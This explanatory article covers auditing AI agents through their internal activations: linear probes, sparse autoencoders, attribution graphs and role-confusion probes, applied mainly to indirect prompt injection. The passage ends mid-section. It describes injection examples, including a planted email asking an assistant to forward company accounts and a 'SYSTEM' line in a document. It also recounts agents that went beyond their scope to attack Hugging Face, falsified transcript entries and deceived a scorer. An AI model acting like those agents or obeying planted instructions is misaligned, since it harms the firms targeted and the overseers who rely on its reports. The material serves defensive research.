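# Mechanistic interpretability for auditing AI agents

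## What does it mean to audit an AI agent from its internal activity?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between its input and its output. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching an inbox or running a command, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task. Auditing an agent from its internal activity means reading these internal numbers during a run, or recomputing them afterwards, to learn something that the agent's visible behaviour does not show.

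In the cases that matter here, an auditor wants to learn whose instructions the agent is following. An agent gets its task at the start and then reads web pages, emails, files and tool results, much of it written by strangers. Any of that text may pull it away from the task. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from fairly simple tools, such as small classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input and measures of where its attention goes. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the same numbers as a sum of candidate concepts, mostly to study other kinds of behaviour.

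### One run of an agent

Suppose a firm gives its staff an AI email assistant. The developer's system prompt, a text that opens every session, tells the model to help employees with their email and never to send company files outside the firm. An employee then asks for a summary of the morning's emails. The system prompt and the employee's request are the original instructions.

The software around the model combines them with a list of available tools into a single prompt. It then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. The model responds with new tokens. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, either writes a final reply or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model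 again.

The email assistant first requests the inbox, and the software appends four emails to the model's input. Three are ordinary. The fourth, from a stranger, opens with a question about a delivery, then asks whoever processes the message to forward the firm's quarterly accounts to an outside address. The model computes its next action from the system prompt, the employee's request, its own tool call and all four emails. It might write the summary, or it might call the tool that opens files and then the one that sends mail.

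An agent that forwards the accounts still has the original instructions, including the prohibition, in its prompt. Bolin points out that in Codex each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Long runs complicate this because an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and when the stream passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in for the conversation so far.

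### Which text counts as an instruction

Developers label each stretch of the stream with a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool output. In the ranking most research uses, as given in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), system text outranks the user and the user outranks tools. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked role. Researchers call this rule the instruction hierarchy, after *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which set it out. That paper also found that training a model on examples of the rule worked far better than stating the rule in the system prompt. OpenAI has since built its public rulebook for model behaviour around a similar "chain of command", which gives every instruction an authority level, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

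Under this ranking, the agent should not follow the fourth email's request to forward the accounts, because the request comes from tool output, which ranks lowest, and contradicts the system prompt, which ranks highest. But nothing in the model's architecture enforces the ranking. Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same layers in one token sequence, and Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, note that models have no hard boundary between instructions and data. Training teaches models to follow the ranking, more or less reliably.

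An auditor also cannot simply search tool output for commands. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that a message is not inherently an instruction or data. In its example, an agent retrieves an email under a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. The email is plain information in one context, but in another the same email amounts to a directive to share those details and so conflicts with the system prompt. If the employee had asked the assistant to answer the morning's questions, the stranger's question about the delivery would have become part of the job, but the line about the accounts would still have broken the system prompt's rule.

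That line is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that someone plants in material the agent will read so that the agent does something its user did not ask for. In a direct injection, the malicious text is in the user's own prompt. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can write into the data an agent fetches, such as the body of an email, but cannot change the agent's instructions or code.

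How often such attacks work depends heavily on the effort behind them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. According to CAISI's *Technical Blog*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest one testers wrote for this model succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. CAISI also found that repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed, which probably applies better to newer models. On a set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts, because a model that samples its output can treat the same email differently each time.

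An agent can also stray from its task without being attacked. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of language model agents, defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal its instructions specified, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) follows it up with newer models. Suppose the employee asks the email assistant to work through a backlog of two thousand messages and flag every complaint, but several hundred messages in, it is quickly archiving everything and flagging nothing. An auditor can point to the line where an injection appears in the stream, but drift may have no such location, which makes it harder to label examples of drift and train a detector on them.

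### What there is to read inside a model

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to the vector. *BlockCert* (2025) writes a typical layer as

$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}_\ell\big(x_{1:T}^{(\ell)}\big) + \text{MLP}_\ell\big(x_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $x_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$. The attention term (Attn) brings in information from other tokens in the stream. The MLP term, a small network of its own, transforms what is already at that token. Since every layer reads from this running vector and writes its result back into it, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) explains, researchers call it the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token.

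Attention allows one activation to carry information about a whole run. When the email assistant is about to choose its next action, attention has already had dozens of opportunities to move information from the system prompt, the request and the fourth email into the vector at the last token. Dong and colleagues take their readings at about this point, next to the marker that opens the assistant's turn and before the model has produced any of its reply.

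To get from a few thousand numbers to an answer, they use a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

$$z = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The researcher collects many activations with known labels, such as "the latest tool result contains an injection" and "it does not", and adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until $z$ is high for the first group and low for the second. A standard function then converts $z$ into a probability. This process does not change the model. Computational linguists first used probes to test whether models encode properties such as parts of speech, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists probes among the field's most widely used tools.

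A successful probe shows that a classifier can read the information from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see if the model's behaviour changes too. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes probing as a common way to shortlist the parts of a model worth testing like this. A probe can also detect something other than what it was meant to find. If every injected email in the training set is longer than every clean one, a probe trained to detect injections may well be detecting length instead.

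The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two injected emails 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. It orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. It is easy to read too much into the score because it doesn't involve an alarm threshold. Even with a high AUROC, if an operator sets the threshold so that 5% of clean emails trigger the alarm, an assistant that reads a thousand clean emails a day will produce fifty false alarms a day.

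### Present, recognised, acted on

An auditor who uses a probe on the email assistant could be checking whether the text the agent has read contains a planted instruction, whether the model has recognised the instruction as planted, or whether the model is acting on it. Gupta and Tembey treat these as distinct events, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion in this literature.

Anyone with the fourth email can check whether an injection is present without opening the model. Dong and colleagues accordingly count a step as exposed if the most recent tool result contains an attack, whatever the agent does next. Checking whether the model recognises the injection requires looking at its activations or its written reasoning. Whether it acts on the instruction is a matter of behaviour, which may not be settled yet when the model reads it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) builds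 its experiment on this possibility, freezing a run at the first step where the injection is in view and then letting the agent continue from there many times. The continuations share every token up to that step and differ only in what the model samples afterwards. If the agent complies in some continuations but not others, a measurement taken at the frozen step can at best give a probability of compliance.

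Ideally, the email assistant notices the line about the accounts, mentions it in the summary and forwards nothing. The answer to the first two questions is then yes, and the answer to the third is no. A presence detector would raise the same alarm here as it would if the assistant had forwarded the accounts.

An agent can recognize an injection and still comply with it, and this isn't rare. Gupta and Tembey cite an analysis by Dong's group of 634 steps in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an injection in view and a probe flagged it. In 47.0% of these steps, the model's written reasoning explicitly identified the risk, but the model took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never discussed the risk. On the same model, probes for exposure to an injection reached AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 on data they had not seen, compared with 0.825 to 0.891 for probes trained to predict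 whether the attack succeeded. At least on this model, attack success, which auditors most want to know about, seems harder to detect from internal activity than exposure.

### Why not just read the transcript?

Agents leave a log of every tool call, and most current models also write out a chain of thought, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a kind of "thinking aloud". Reading these records takes fewer resources than reading activations and doesn't require access to the model's weights. The best public test of how much an investigator can learn from them is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

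The agents were taking an internal test of hacking skill, and their instructions limited them to one specified way of solving each task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had begun exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents on the board received requests and assignments from other agents, and METR thinks they may have taken these as instructions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also lists messages between models among the causes, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. The agents departed from their original instructions under the influence of later inputs, on a large scale and with no outside attacker. Many agents also joined the attack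 even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was out of scope.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Neither source recorded activations. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. METR describes all the cases it found as small tests that were easy to spot. It thinks more thorough tampering is unlikely but could not rule it out. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may be about different logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside the investigation's scope.

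The volume of text was arguably the bigger obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of around $400,000 in computing credits. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured how well current models do this kind of reading. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task's scoring and about 80% of cases where a model hid its abilities.

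The incident does not clearly show a need to look inside the model, because nobody was reading the chains of thought as they appeared. OpenAI says that its present system for monitoring them, had it been running, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. The written record is weaker evidence on questions such as whether a given agent treated a peer's message as an order or as a useful tip for a task it was already determined to pass.

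Activations might have helped with that, but the investigators could not get them. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated, encrypted and restricted it after the incident. Recomputing activations from a transcript requires the model's weights and a transcript that matches what the model actually processed. Running the text through a different model only partly makes up for not having the weights. Dong and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3-8B could detect injections in other models' transcripts about as well as probes on those models themselves. This works because the presence of an injection is a property of the text, but it cannot show how the original model interpreted the injection.

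## How can a sparse autoencoder show which instruction a model is tracking?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to express a model's activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary. People work out afterwards what each item stands for, so an SAE, unlike a linear probe, does not need labelled examples of something chosen in advance. If one item were active when the email assistant works on the employee's request, and another when it works on a stranger's instruction, an auditor could watch both during a run. Researchers have so far looked into whether real dictionaries contain such a pair only in small experiments.

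### Why not read single neurons?

Recording which texts activate each neuron, an individual unit inside a layer's MLP, mostly fails to show what a model is doing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron does several seemingly unrelated jobs. If the same neuron responds to commands in emails, cooking steps and Portuguese verbs, an auditor learns very little from a high value on it.

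The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts than neurons, so it cannot give each concept its own neuron. Instead it represents each concept as a direction, a particular pattern across many numbers, which researchers call a feature. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so concepts stored this way interfere only slightly, provided that few are active at the same time. This is still a hypothesis about how models work, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that the idea of a feature is still "fuzzy".

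### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE tries to recover these directions from the activations alone. Writing $\mathbf{x}$ for an activation, the first half of the network, the encoder, computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

$W$ has one row for each feature in the dictionary, and multiplying by it measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points in each row's direction. The constants in $\mathbf{b}$ shift the results up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The outcome $\mathbf{f}$ is a list of codes, one per feature, most of them zero. The second half, the decoder, builds an approximation of the original activation from the codes:

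$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{c}$$

Each column of $D$ is a feature's direction, and the feature's code sets how much of that direction is added to the sum. The constant $\mathbf{c}$ is the same for every token. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) used 16,384 features for activations of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and allowed about 20 features to be active per token.

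Training adjusts both halves to reduce a loss, while the language model itself stays as it is. In the common version, which *Follow the Features* (2026) writes out, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, weighted by $\alpha$. Without the penalty, the network could use hundreds of features on every token and reconstruct the activation perfectly, but nobody could interpret the result.

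The L1 penalty makes active codes smaller than they should be, because shrinking a code always reduces the penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several ways to avoid this. A TopK SAE controls sparsity directly by keeping the $k$ largest codes for each token and setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold and sets codes below it to zero.

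These objectives reward accurate reconstruction from few features and don't refer to instructions or users. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat whether the features match a structure that somebody cares about as a separate question. A dictionary could easily lack a feature for "the user's request" because having one would not have reduced the loss by much. The dictionary also doesn't capture all of the activation. The ordinary BatchTopK SAE that Luo and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B accounted for 73% of the variance in the model's activations, and an auditor who looks only at features would miss whatever is in the other 27%.

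### A worked example in two dimensions

In this hypothetical example, a model's activations have only two numbers, and its SAE has three features. The labels are invented. Feature 1 has direction (1, 0) and stands for "user's request". Feature 2 has direction (0, 1) and stands for "instruction inside a document". Feature 3 has direction (−0.6, −0.8) and no label yet. The encoder and decoder use the same directions, every entry of $\mathbf{b}$ is −0.2, and $\mathbf{c}$ is zero.

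While the email assistant is processing the employee's request, a token has the activation (2.0, 0.5). Feature 1 gets 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 and feature 2 gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Feature 3 gets −1.2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −1.8, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder adds 1.8 × (1, 0) and 0.3 × (0, 1) to get (1.8, 0.3), which is 0.2 below the original in each coordinate. The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Later, the assistant reads the fourth email, and a token there has the activation (0.4, 1.9).

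| Token | Activation | Feature 1, "user's request" | Feature 2, "instruction inside a document" | Feature 3 | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (2.0, 0.5) | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0 | (1.8, 0.3) | 0.08 |
| Later | (0.4, 1.9) | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0 | (0.2, 1.7) | 0.08 |

A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ would keep only the 1.8 on the early token and set the 0.3 to zero, even though the activation points slightly in feature 2's direction. A zero therefore means only that the feature was not among the $k$ largest, so the information may still be present in the activation.

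Feature 3 shows how three concepts can share two dimensions. If it is the only concept present, with strength 1, the activation is (−0.6, −0.8), features 1 and 2 stay at zero, and feature 3 gets a code of 0.8. If features 1 and 3 are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.4, −0.8), and each gets a code of only 0.2 because their directions partly cancel. Real dictionaries use far more dimensions, but the same interference can occur whenever overlapping features are active together.

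An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, so features about an email naturally dominate on a token in the middle of it. Their dominance in the table therefore doesn't show that the assistant has switched from following the employee's instructions to following the stranger's. Codes taken just before the agent chooses its next action, where Dong and colleagues placed their probes, would be more informative.

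### From a transcript to a test of cause

To audit a real run, the auditor feeds the transcript through the model, saves the activations at one or more layers and encodes them. A transcript of 50,000 tokens with 20 active features per token gives a million feature activations, so some of the filtering has to be automatic. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, describes one way to do this. Its SAE tool takes activations at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 50 fixed prompts and keeps the 50 strongest features at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discards features for syntax and other low-level properties of the text, along with positions where the active features do not form a coherent group. The auditor reads the labels of the remaining features.

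The labels usually come from a language model too. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical method, in which the model is shown ten texts where the feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and ten where it was not, and is asked to describe what the feature responds to. A common check is to have a model predict, from the description alone, where the feature will be active in texts it has not seen, and to compare the predictions with the actual codes. For such descriptions, *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports scores of 82% and 84% for two automated methods and 58% for human experts, so automation does not obviously make the descriptions worse.

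A label of this kind describes when a feature is active, but not how it affects the output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that describes the two separately. In their example, a feature is active on words about cats, but strengthening it makes the model more likely to write words like "cute" and "lovely". Among features for which both descriptions were reliable, the two were not equivalent in 70.7% of cases. The work used small models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. An auditor therefore can't assume that a feature active on instructions inside documents makes the model more likely to obey them. It could instead make the model more likely to refuse, or to mention the document in a summary.

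The next step is a comparison. The auditor runs the same inbox twice, once with the line about the quarterly accounts and once with a harmless line of similar length in its place, and looks for features that are active only in the first run. A single pair would turn up plenty of accidents, so this takes many pairs. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, whose results come below, score each feature $j$ by how often it switches on:

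$$C_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{i,j}^{\text{with}} > 0 \ \text{and} \ f_{i,j}^{\text{without}} = 0\big]$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 if the feature is active in pair $i$ with the instruction and inactive without it. A feature that meets this condition in 720 of 800 pairs scores 0.9.

So far the auditor has only a correlation. To test whether a feature matters to the agent's choice, the auditor edits it during the run and lets the model continue. Ablation removes the feature, and steering adds more of its direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the chosen codes and leaving everything else in the activation alone:

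$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + D(\mathbf{f}' - \mathbf{f})$$

where $\mathbf{f}'$ is the edited list of codes. In the toy example, ablating feature 2 on the later token changes its code from 1.7 to 0 and leaves the activation (0.4, 0.2). The leftover 0.2 in the second direction is part of the reconstruction error, which the edit preserves. An auditor who simply swapped in the edited reconstruction would get (0.2, 0) instead. That would halve the component for the user's request as well, and any change in behaviour could come from that.

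Suppose the email assistant forwards the accounts in six of ten continuations from the same point, but in none after the ablation, and an equally large edit in a random direction changes nothing. That would be decent evidence that the ablation acted on something relevant, though ten continuations is a small sample. A lack of effect is harder to interpret, because a model may have several routes to the same action and so behave the same way without a feature it really uses. An edit can also change a model's behavior without showing how the unedited model produces it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where an edit changed a model's answer through a part of the network that is normally dormant.

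### Features that appear with an instruction

He and colleagues carried out most of this procedure on ordinary instructions. They used Gemma-2-2b, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8b, with existing SAEs of 65,000, 131,000 and 32,000 features respectively. The instructions were to translate a sentence into French, Chinese or English, to summarise a text, and to include a given keyword. For each instruction, they made 800 pairs of samples, with and without the instruction. They worded each instruction in six ways, including in Chinese, German and Japanese, so that the features they found would reflect the task more than a particular phrase.

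Some of the top-ranked features seem to match the instruction. For "Translate the sentence to French", one feature in layer 25 of Gemma-2-2b is active on the names of languages and on words like "to" and "from", and another mostly promotes the word "French". The match weakens further down the ranking, and the fourteenth and fifteenth features have no clear connection to the task.

The researchers then removed the instruction from the prompt and steered with the features instead. When they used only the top feature, or only the one that responds to language names, the model never followed the missing instruction. Five features had almost no effect. With 15, Gemma-2-2b complied fully with the French instruction about 25% of the time and at least partly about 70% of the time, and adding more features reduced compliance. Across the other tasks and models, He and colleagues report full compliance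 above 30%. They conclude that a model represents an instruction through a group of features, which would make it harder to track a user's request by watching a single one.

Partial compliance is a loose measure, though. It counted one garbled output that announced a French translation and then continued in English. Some of the steered features directly promote the word "French", so they may partly make the model talk about French without making it translate. Steering worked best at the last layer, where partial compliance was 64%. Compliance fell to 33% one layer earlier, and steering failed at the layers before that. This pattern fits the same explanation, since features so close to the output may have more to do with the next word than with a task the model is tracking.

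The features were mostly stronger and more consistent when the instruction came after the text to be translated than when it came before. Steering also worked better, with full compliance of 23% compared with 14%. This matters for agents because injected instructions come after the original ones. If instruction features respond more strongly to whatever is nearest the end, an auditor who compares raw strengths will tend to conclude that the agent will follow the later instruction, regardless of which one it goes on to follow.

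Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, got a different result with single features. The experiment tested Gemma-2-9b-it on formatting instructions from IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Xie listed the strongest features at the last token of each prompt with and without the instruction, then removed from the first list any feature that was also in the second. For the instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format, this removed two general programming features and left three whose public labels mention JSON. Steering with each of the three alone produced the right format in 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of cases.

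Two cruder methods did better. Appending the word "JSON" to the prompt gave 67.1%, and adding the average difference between activations with and without the instruction, which doesn't use an SAE, gave 97.6%. For the instruction to write in lower case, two features, each used alone, reached 91.1% and 92.2%. The average difference reached 95.6%, and just giving the instruction reached 80.0%. The two features' labels concern things like audio and punctuation, so an auditor who searched the labels for "lower case" would have missed both. The test sets are small, since the percentages are consistent with 82 prompts for JSON and 90 for lower case.

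The two experiments may disagree about single features because they tested different kinds of instruction. Lower case is a surface property that the model can apply to any word, while translation requires different words throughout. Xie and the SAIF team also steered at different layers and strengths. Both experiments compare an instruction with no instruction, so they show that some features respond to an instruction's presence and can sometimes produce the behaviour. Neither gives the model two conflicting instructions, so they don't show which of two instructions a model is tracking.

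### Carrying a signal through an agent's transcript

Luo and colleagues worked with transcripts of agents under attack. Their starting point was the same difficulty that came up in the toy example, that an ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, while an agent may read an injection and act on it hundreds of tokens later. They therefore gave every feature a running state, which mixes its previous value with the code for the current token:

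$$s_{j}^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, s_{j}^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, f_{j}^{(t)}$$

Training sets $\lambda_j$, a number between 0 and 1, for each feature, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. Most features end up fast, with $\lambda_j$ near zero, and track local patterns such as a phrase or a piece of code. A small number are slow and track broader properties such as the topic of a passage.

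The researchers took runs of Llama-3.3-70B agents on the banking, travel and workspace tasks of AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated tasks that CAISI also used. They fed these runs through Gemma-2-2B, which served as an outside monitor, and trained a probe on its features at the last token of the untrusted text to tell injected runs from clean ones. They then applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Ordinary SAE features and fast features gave the strongest signal at the injection itself, but their signal fell towards chance with distance, while the slowest 1% of features kept a clearer signal.

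The slow features' memory alone probably does not explain this. One of the slow features that Luo and colleagues list has a $\lambda_j$ of 0.918, so only about 1% of an activation's contribution remains after 50 tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest the same features also reactivate later, because the model's own activations still carry information about the injection.

The researchers also tested for causation. At various distances, they asked the monitor whether the run contained an injection and added a direction built from slow features to the monitor's activation. This shifted its answer towards yes, and subtracting the direction shifted it towards no. Directions built from ordinary SAE features had small or reversed effects.

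This is the closest that sparse features have come to real agent transcripts in a controlled comparison, but it shows little about what the agent was doing. The activations came from Gemma, a much smaller model than the agent, and the steering changed only Gemma's assessment. Luo and colleagues also used only failed attacks, a sensible precaution that kept the monitor from scoring well by spotting an obviously malicious action. But this means the agent did not carry out the injection in any of the injected runs, so the signal concerns only whether an injection was present.

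### Tracing how features influence each other

A list of active features does not show which of them led to the output. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to show this for one prompt at a time. These graphs usually rely on transcoders, which are related to SAEs. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow the computation from feature to feature.

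Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, with 30 million features across all its layers. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns at the values the real model produced, and they freeze the remaining nonlinear steps too. Each feature's influence on a later one then becomes a term in a sum, shown in the graph as a weighted arrow. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. The researchers remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.

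Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer, Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model and not the original, they checked it by editing features in the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made it answer Sacramento. An auditor would like to do the same with an agent, tracing how a line in an email leads to a tool call and then suppressing the features that connect them.

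Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then their attribution graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Reading a graph also takes a lot of skilled labour. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports useful results from having GPT-5 mini do the annotation, but only for one model, on 15 reference graphs and a simple task about capitals.

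*Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs*, an October 2025 Zenity Labs post by security researcher Max Fomin, applies the method to something like an injection. Fomin tested Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, with its written reasoning turned off. When he asked it directly what happened in Tiananmen Square, it immediately refused to answer. He then told it to read a document. One line in the document, beginning with the word "SYSTEM", asked the same question and told the reader to start with "OK" and give the facts. This time the model partly complied, but it did not describe the events.

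In the graph for this second prompt, the two most likely first words were "OK" and the "I" that starts a refusal. Features for agreement, regret and illegality were active together. Tripling the strength of the regret features at the last token turned the partial answer into an outright refusal. Doubling five features where the document mentions the word "OK" made the model describe what had happened in the square instead. The word "SYSTEM" and the marker closing the document also activated their own features, which affected both the first word and whether the model complied. A filter that discards low-level features, like the one in *AuditBench*, might remove these.

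The interventions are convincing, but they were run on only one prompt and one small model. The user gave no task beyond reading the document, so the injected line competed with the model's trained reluctance to discuss a sensitive subject rather than with an original instruction. Fomin presents the work as a source of research leads and says that injections need a closer look. A second post, Zenity Labs' *Tools of the Trade* (November 2025), examines an indirect injection that arrives through tool use, which is closer to the email assistant's situation.

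The method may work less well on longer transcripts. The graph for the document prompt had a replacement score of 0.45, which means roughly that less than half of the weighted paths from input to output ran through features alone, and the rest passed through error nodes. Fomin expects that this score could fall further as prompts get longer and less like the transcoders' training text. The method also holds attention patterns fixed. A graph can therefore show what happens to a stranger's sentence once attention has carried it to the token where the agent chooses its next action, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that sentence more than to the employee's request.

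## Does a model represent who gave an instruction and which one will win?

A model may attend to a stranger's sentence in an email because it has mistaken the sentence for part of the employee's request. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that prompt injection in general works through such mistakes, which they call role confusion. On their account, a model judges who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds and gives little weight to its role label. Their evidence comes from linear probes, not sparse autoencoders. The main experiment on which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow also used linear probes.

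### A probe that can learn only the role

In ordinary transcripts, style correlates with the role tags, the markers that open and close each stretch of text. Text inside user tags tends to contain requests, while text inside reasoning tags sounds like someone making a plan. A probe trained on such transcripts could score well by recognising questions, without detecting the effect of the tags.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by using text that belongs to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text and made five versions of each passage, wrapped in system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool output tags. The words are identical in all five versions, so only the tags can explain a difference in the activations. The researchers also added random filler where necessary so that a passage's position would not indicate its role.

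The probe reads the activation $\mathbf{h}_t$ of each token in the passage, never the tags themselves, and computes a probability for each role $r$:

$$P(r \mid \mathbf{h}_t) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_r^\top \mathbf{h}_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\mathbf{w}_{r'}^\top \mathbf{h}_t + b_{r'}}}$$

This is an ordinary linear probe with one score per role, and the fraction makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ye and colleagues call a token's probability for the user role its Userness. Systemness and Toolness are the equivalents for system text and tool output.

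### When style and tags disagree

The researchers first tested the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, which they ran through gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. The probe had not been trained on any conversations, so this was a good sign that it worked. The researchers then removed all the tags, and the average for the reasoning was 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still averaged 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

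One conversation about tomatoes is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 200 real conversations and four models. This time they put the text inside tool tags, as happens when the email assistant reads a message from a stranger who writes like an employee. If the tags alone determined Userness, it would fall to about zero.

| Model | Userness of user-style text in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
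|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that models represent "tagged as user text" and "sounds like user text" in the same way, and that style has more influence when the two conflict. The first claim has good support, since a probe that could only learn from tags also responded to style. The second is less secure. The probe measures only the directions that separated the roles on neutral web text. In a real conversation, style may shift an activation far along those directions while other directions still carry information about the tag. The table shows that tags still have some effect, raising Toolness on Qwen3-30B-A3B from 4.1% to 19.5%. A new probe trained to distinguish user-style text in user tags from the same text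 in tool tags might do quite well. So when an auditor finds low Toolness on a line in an email, the model may still represent where the line came from.

For system text, position seems to matter more than style. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text had a Systemness of nearly 100% at the very start of the input, and the score fell steadily after that. When the researchers inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in, it scored only about 5%. Systemness also fell quickly when the system prompt was in its usual place at the start, which could help explain why models neglect the later parts of long system prompts. If the email assistant's rule about company files came at the end of several pages of instructions, the model might barely represent it as a system rule.

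### From perceived role to obedience

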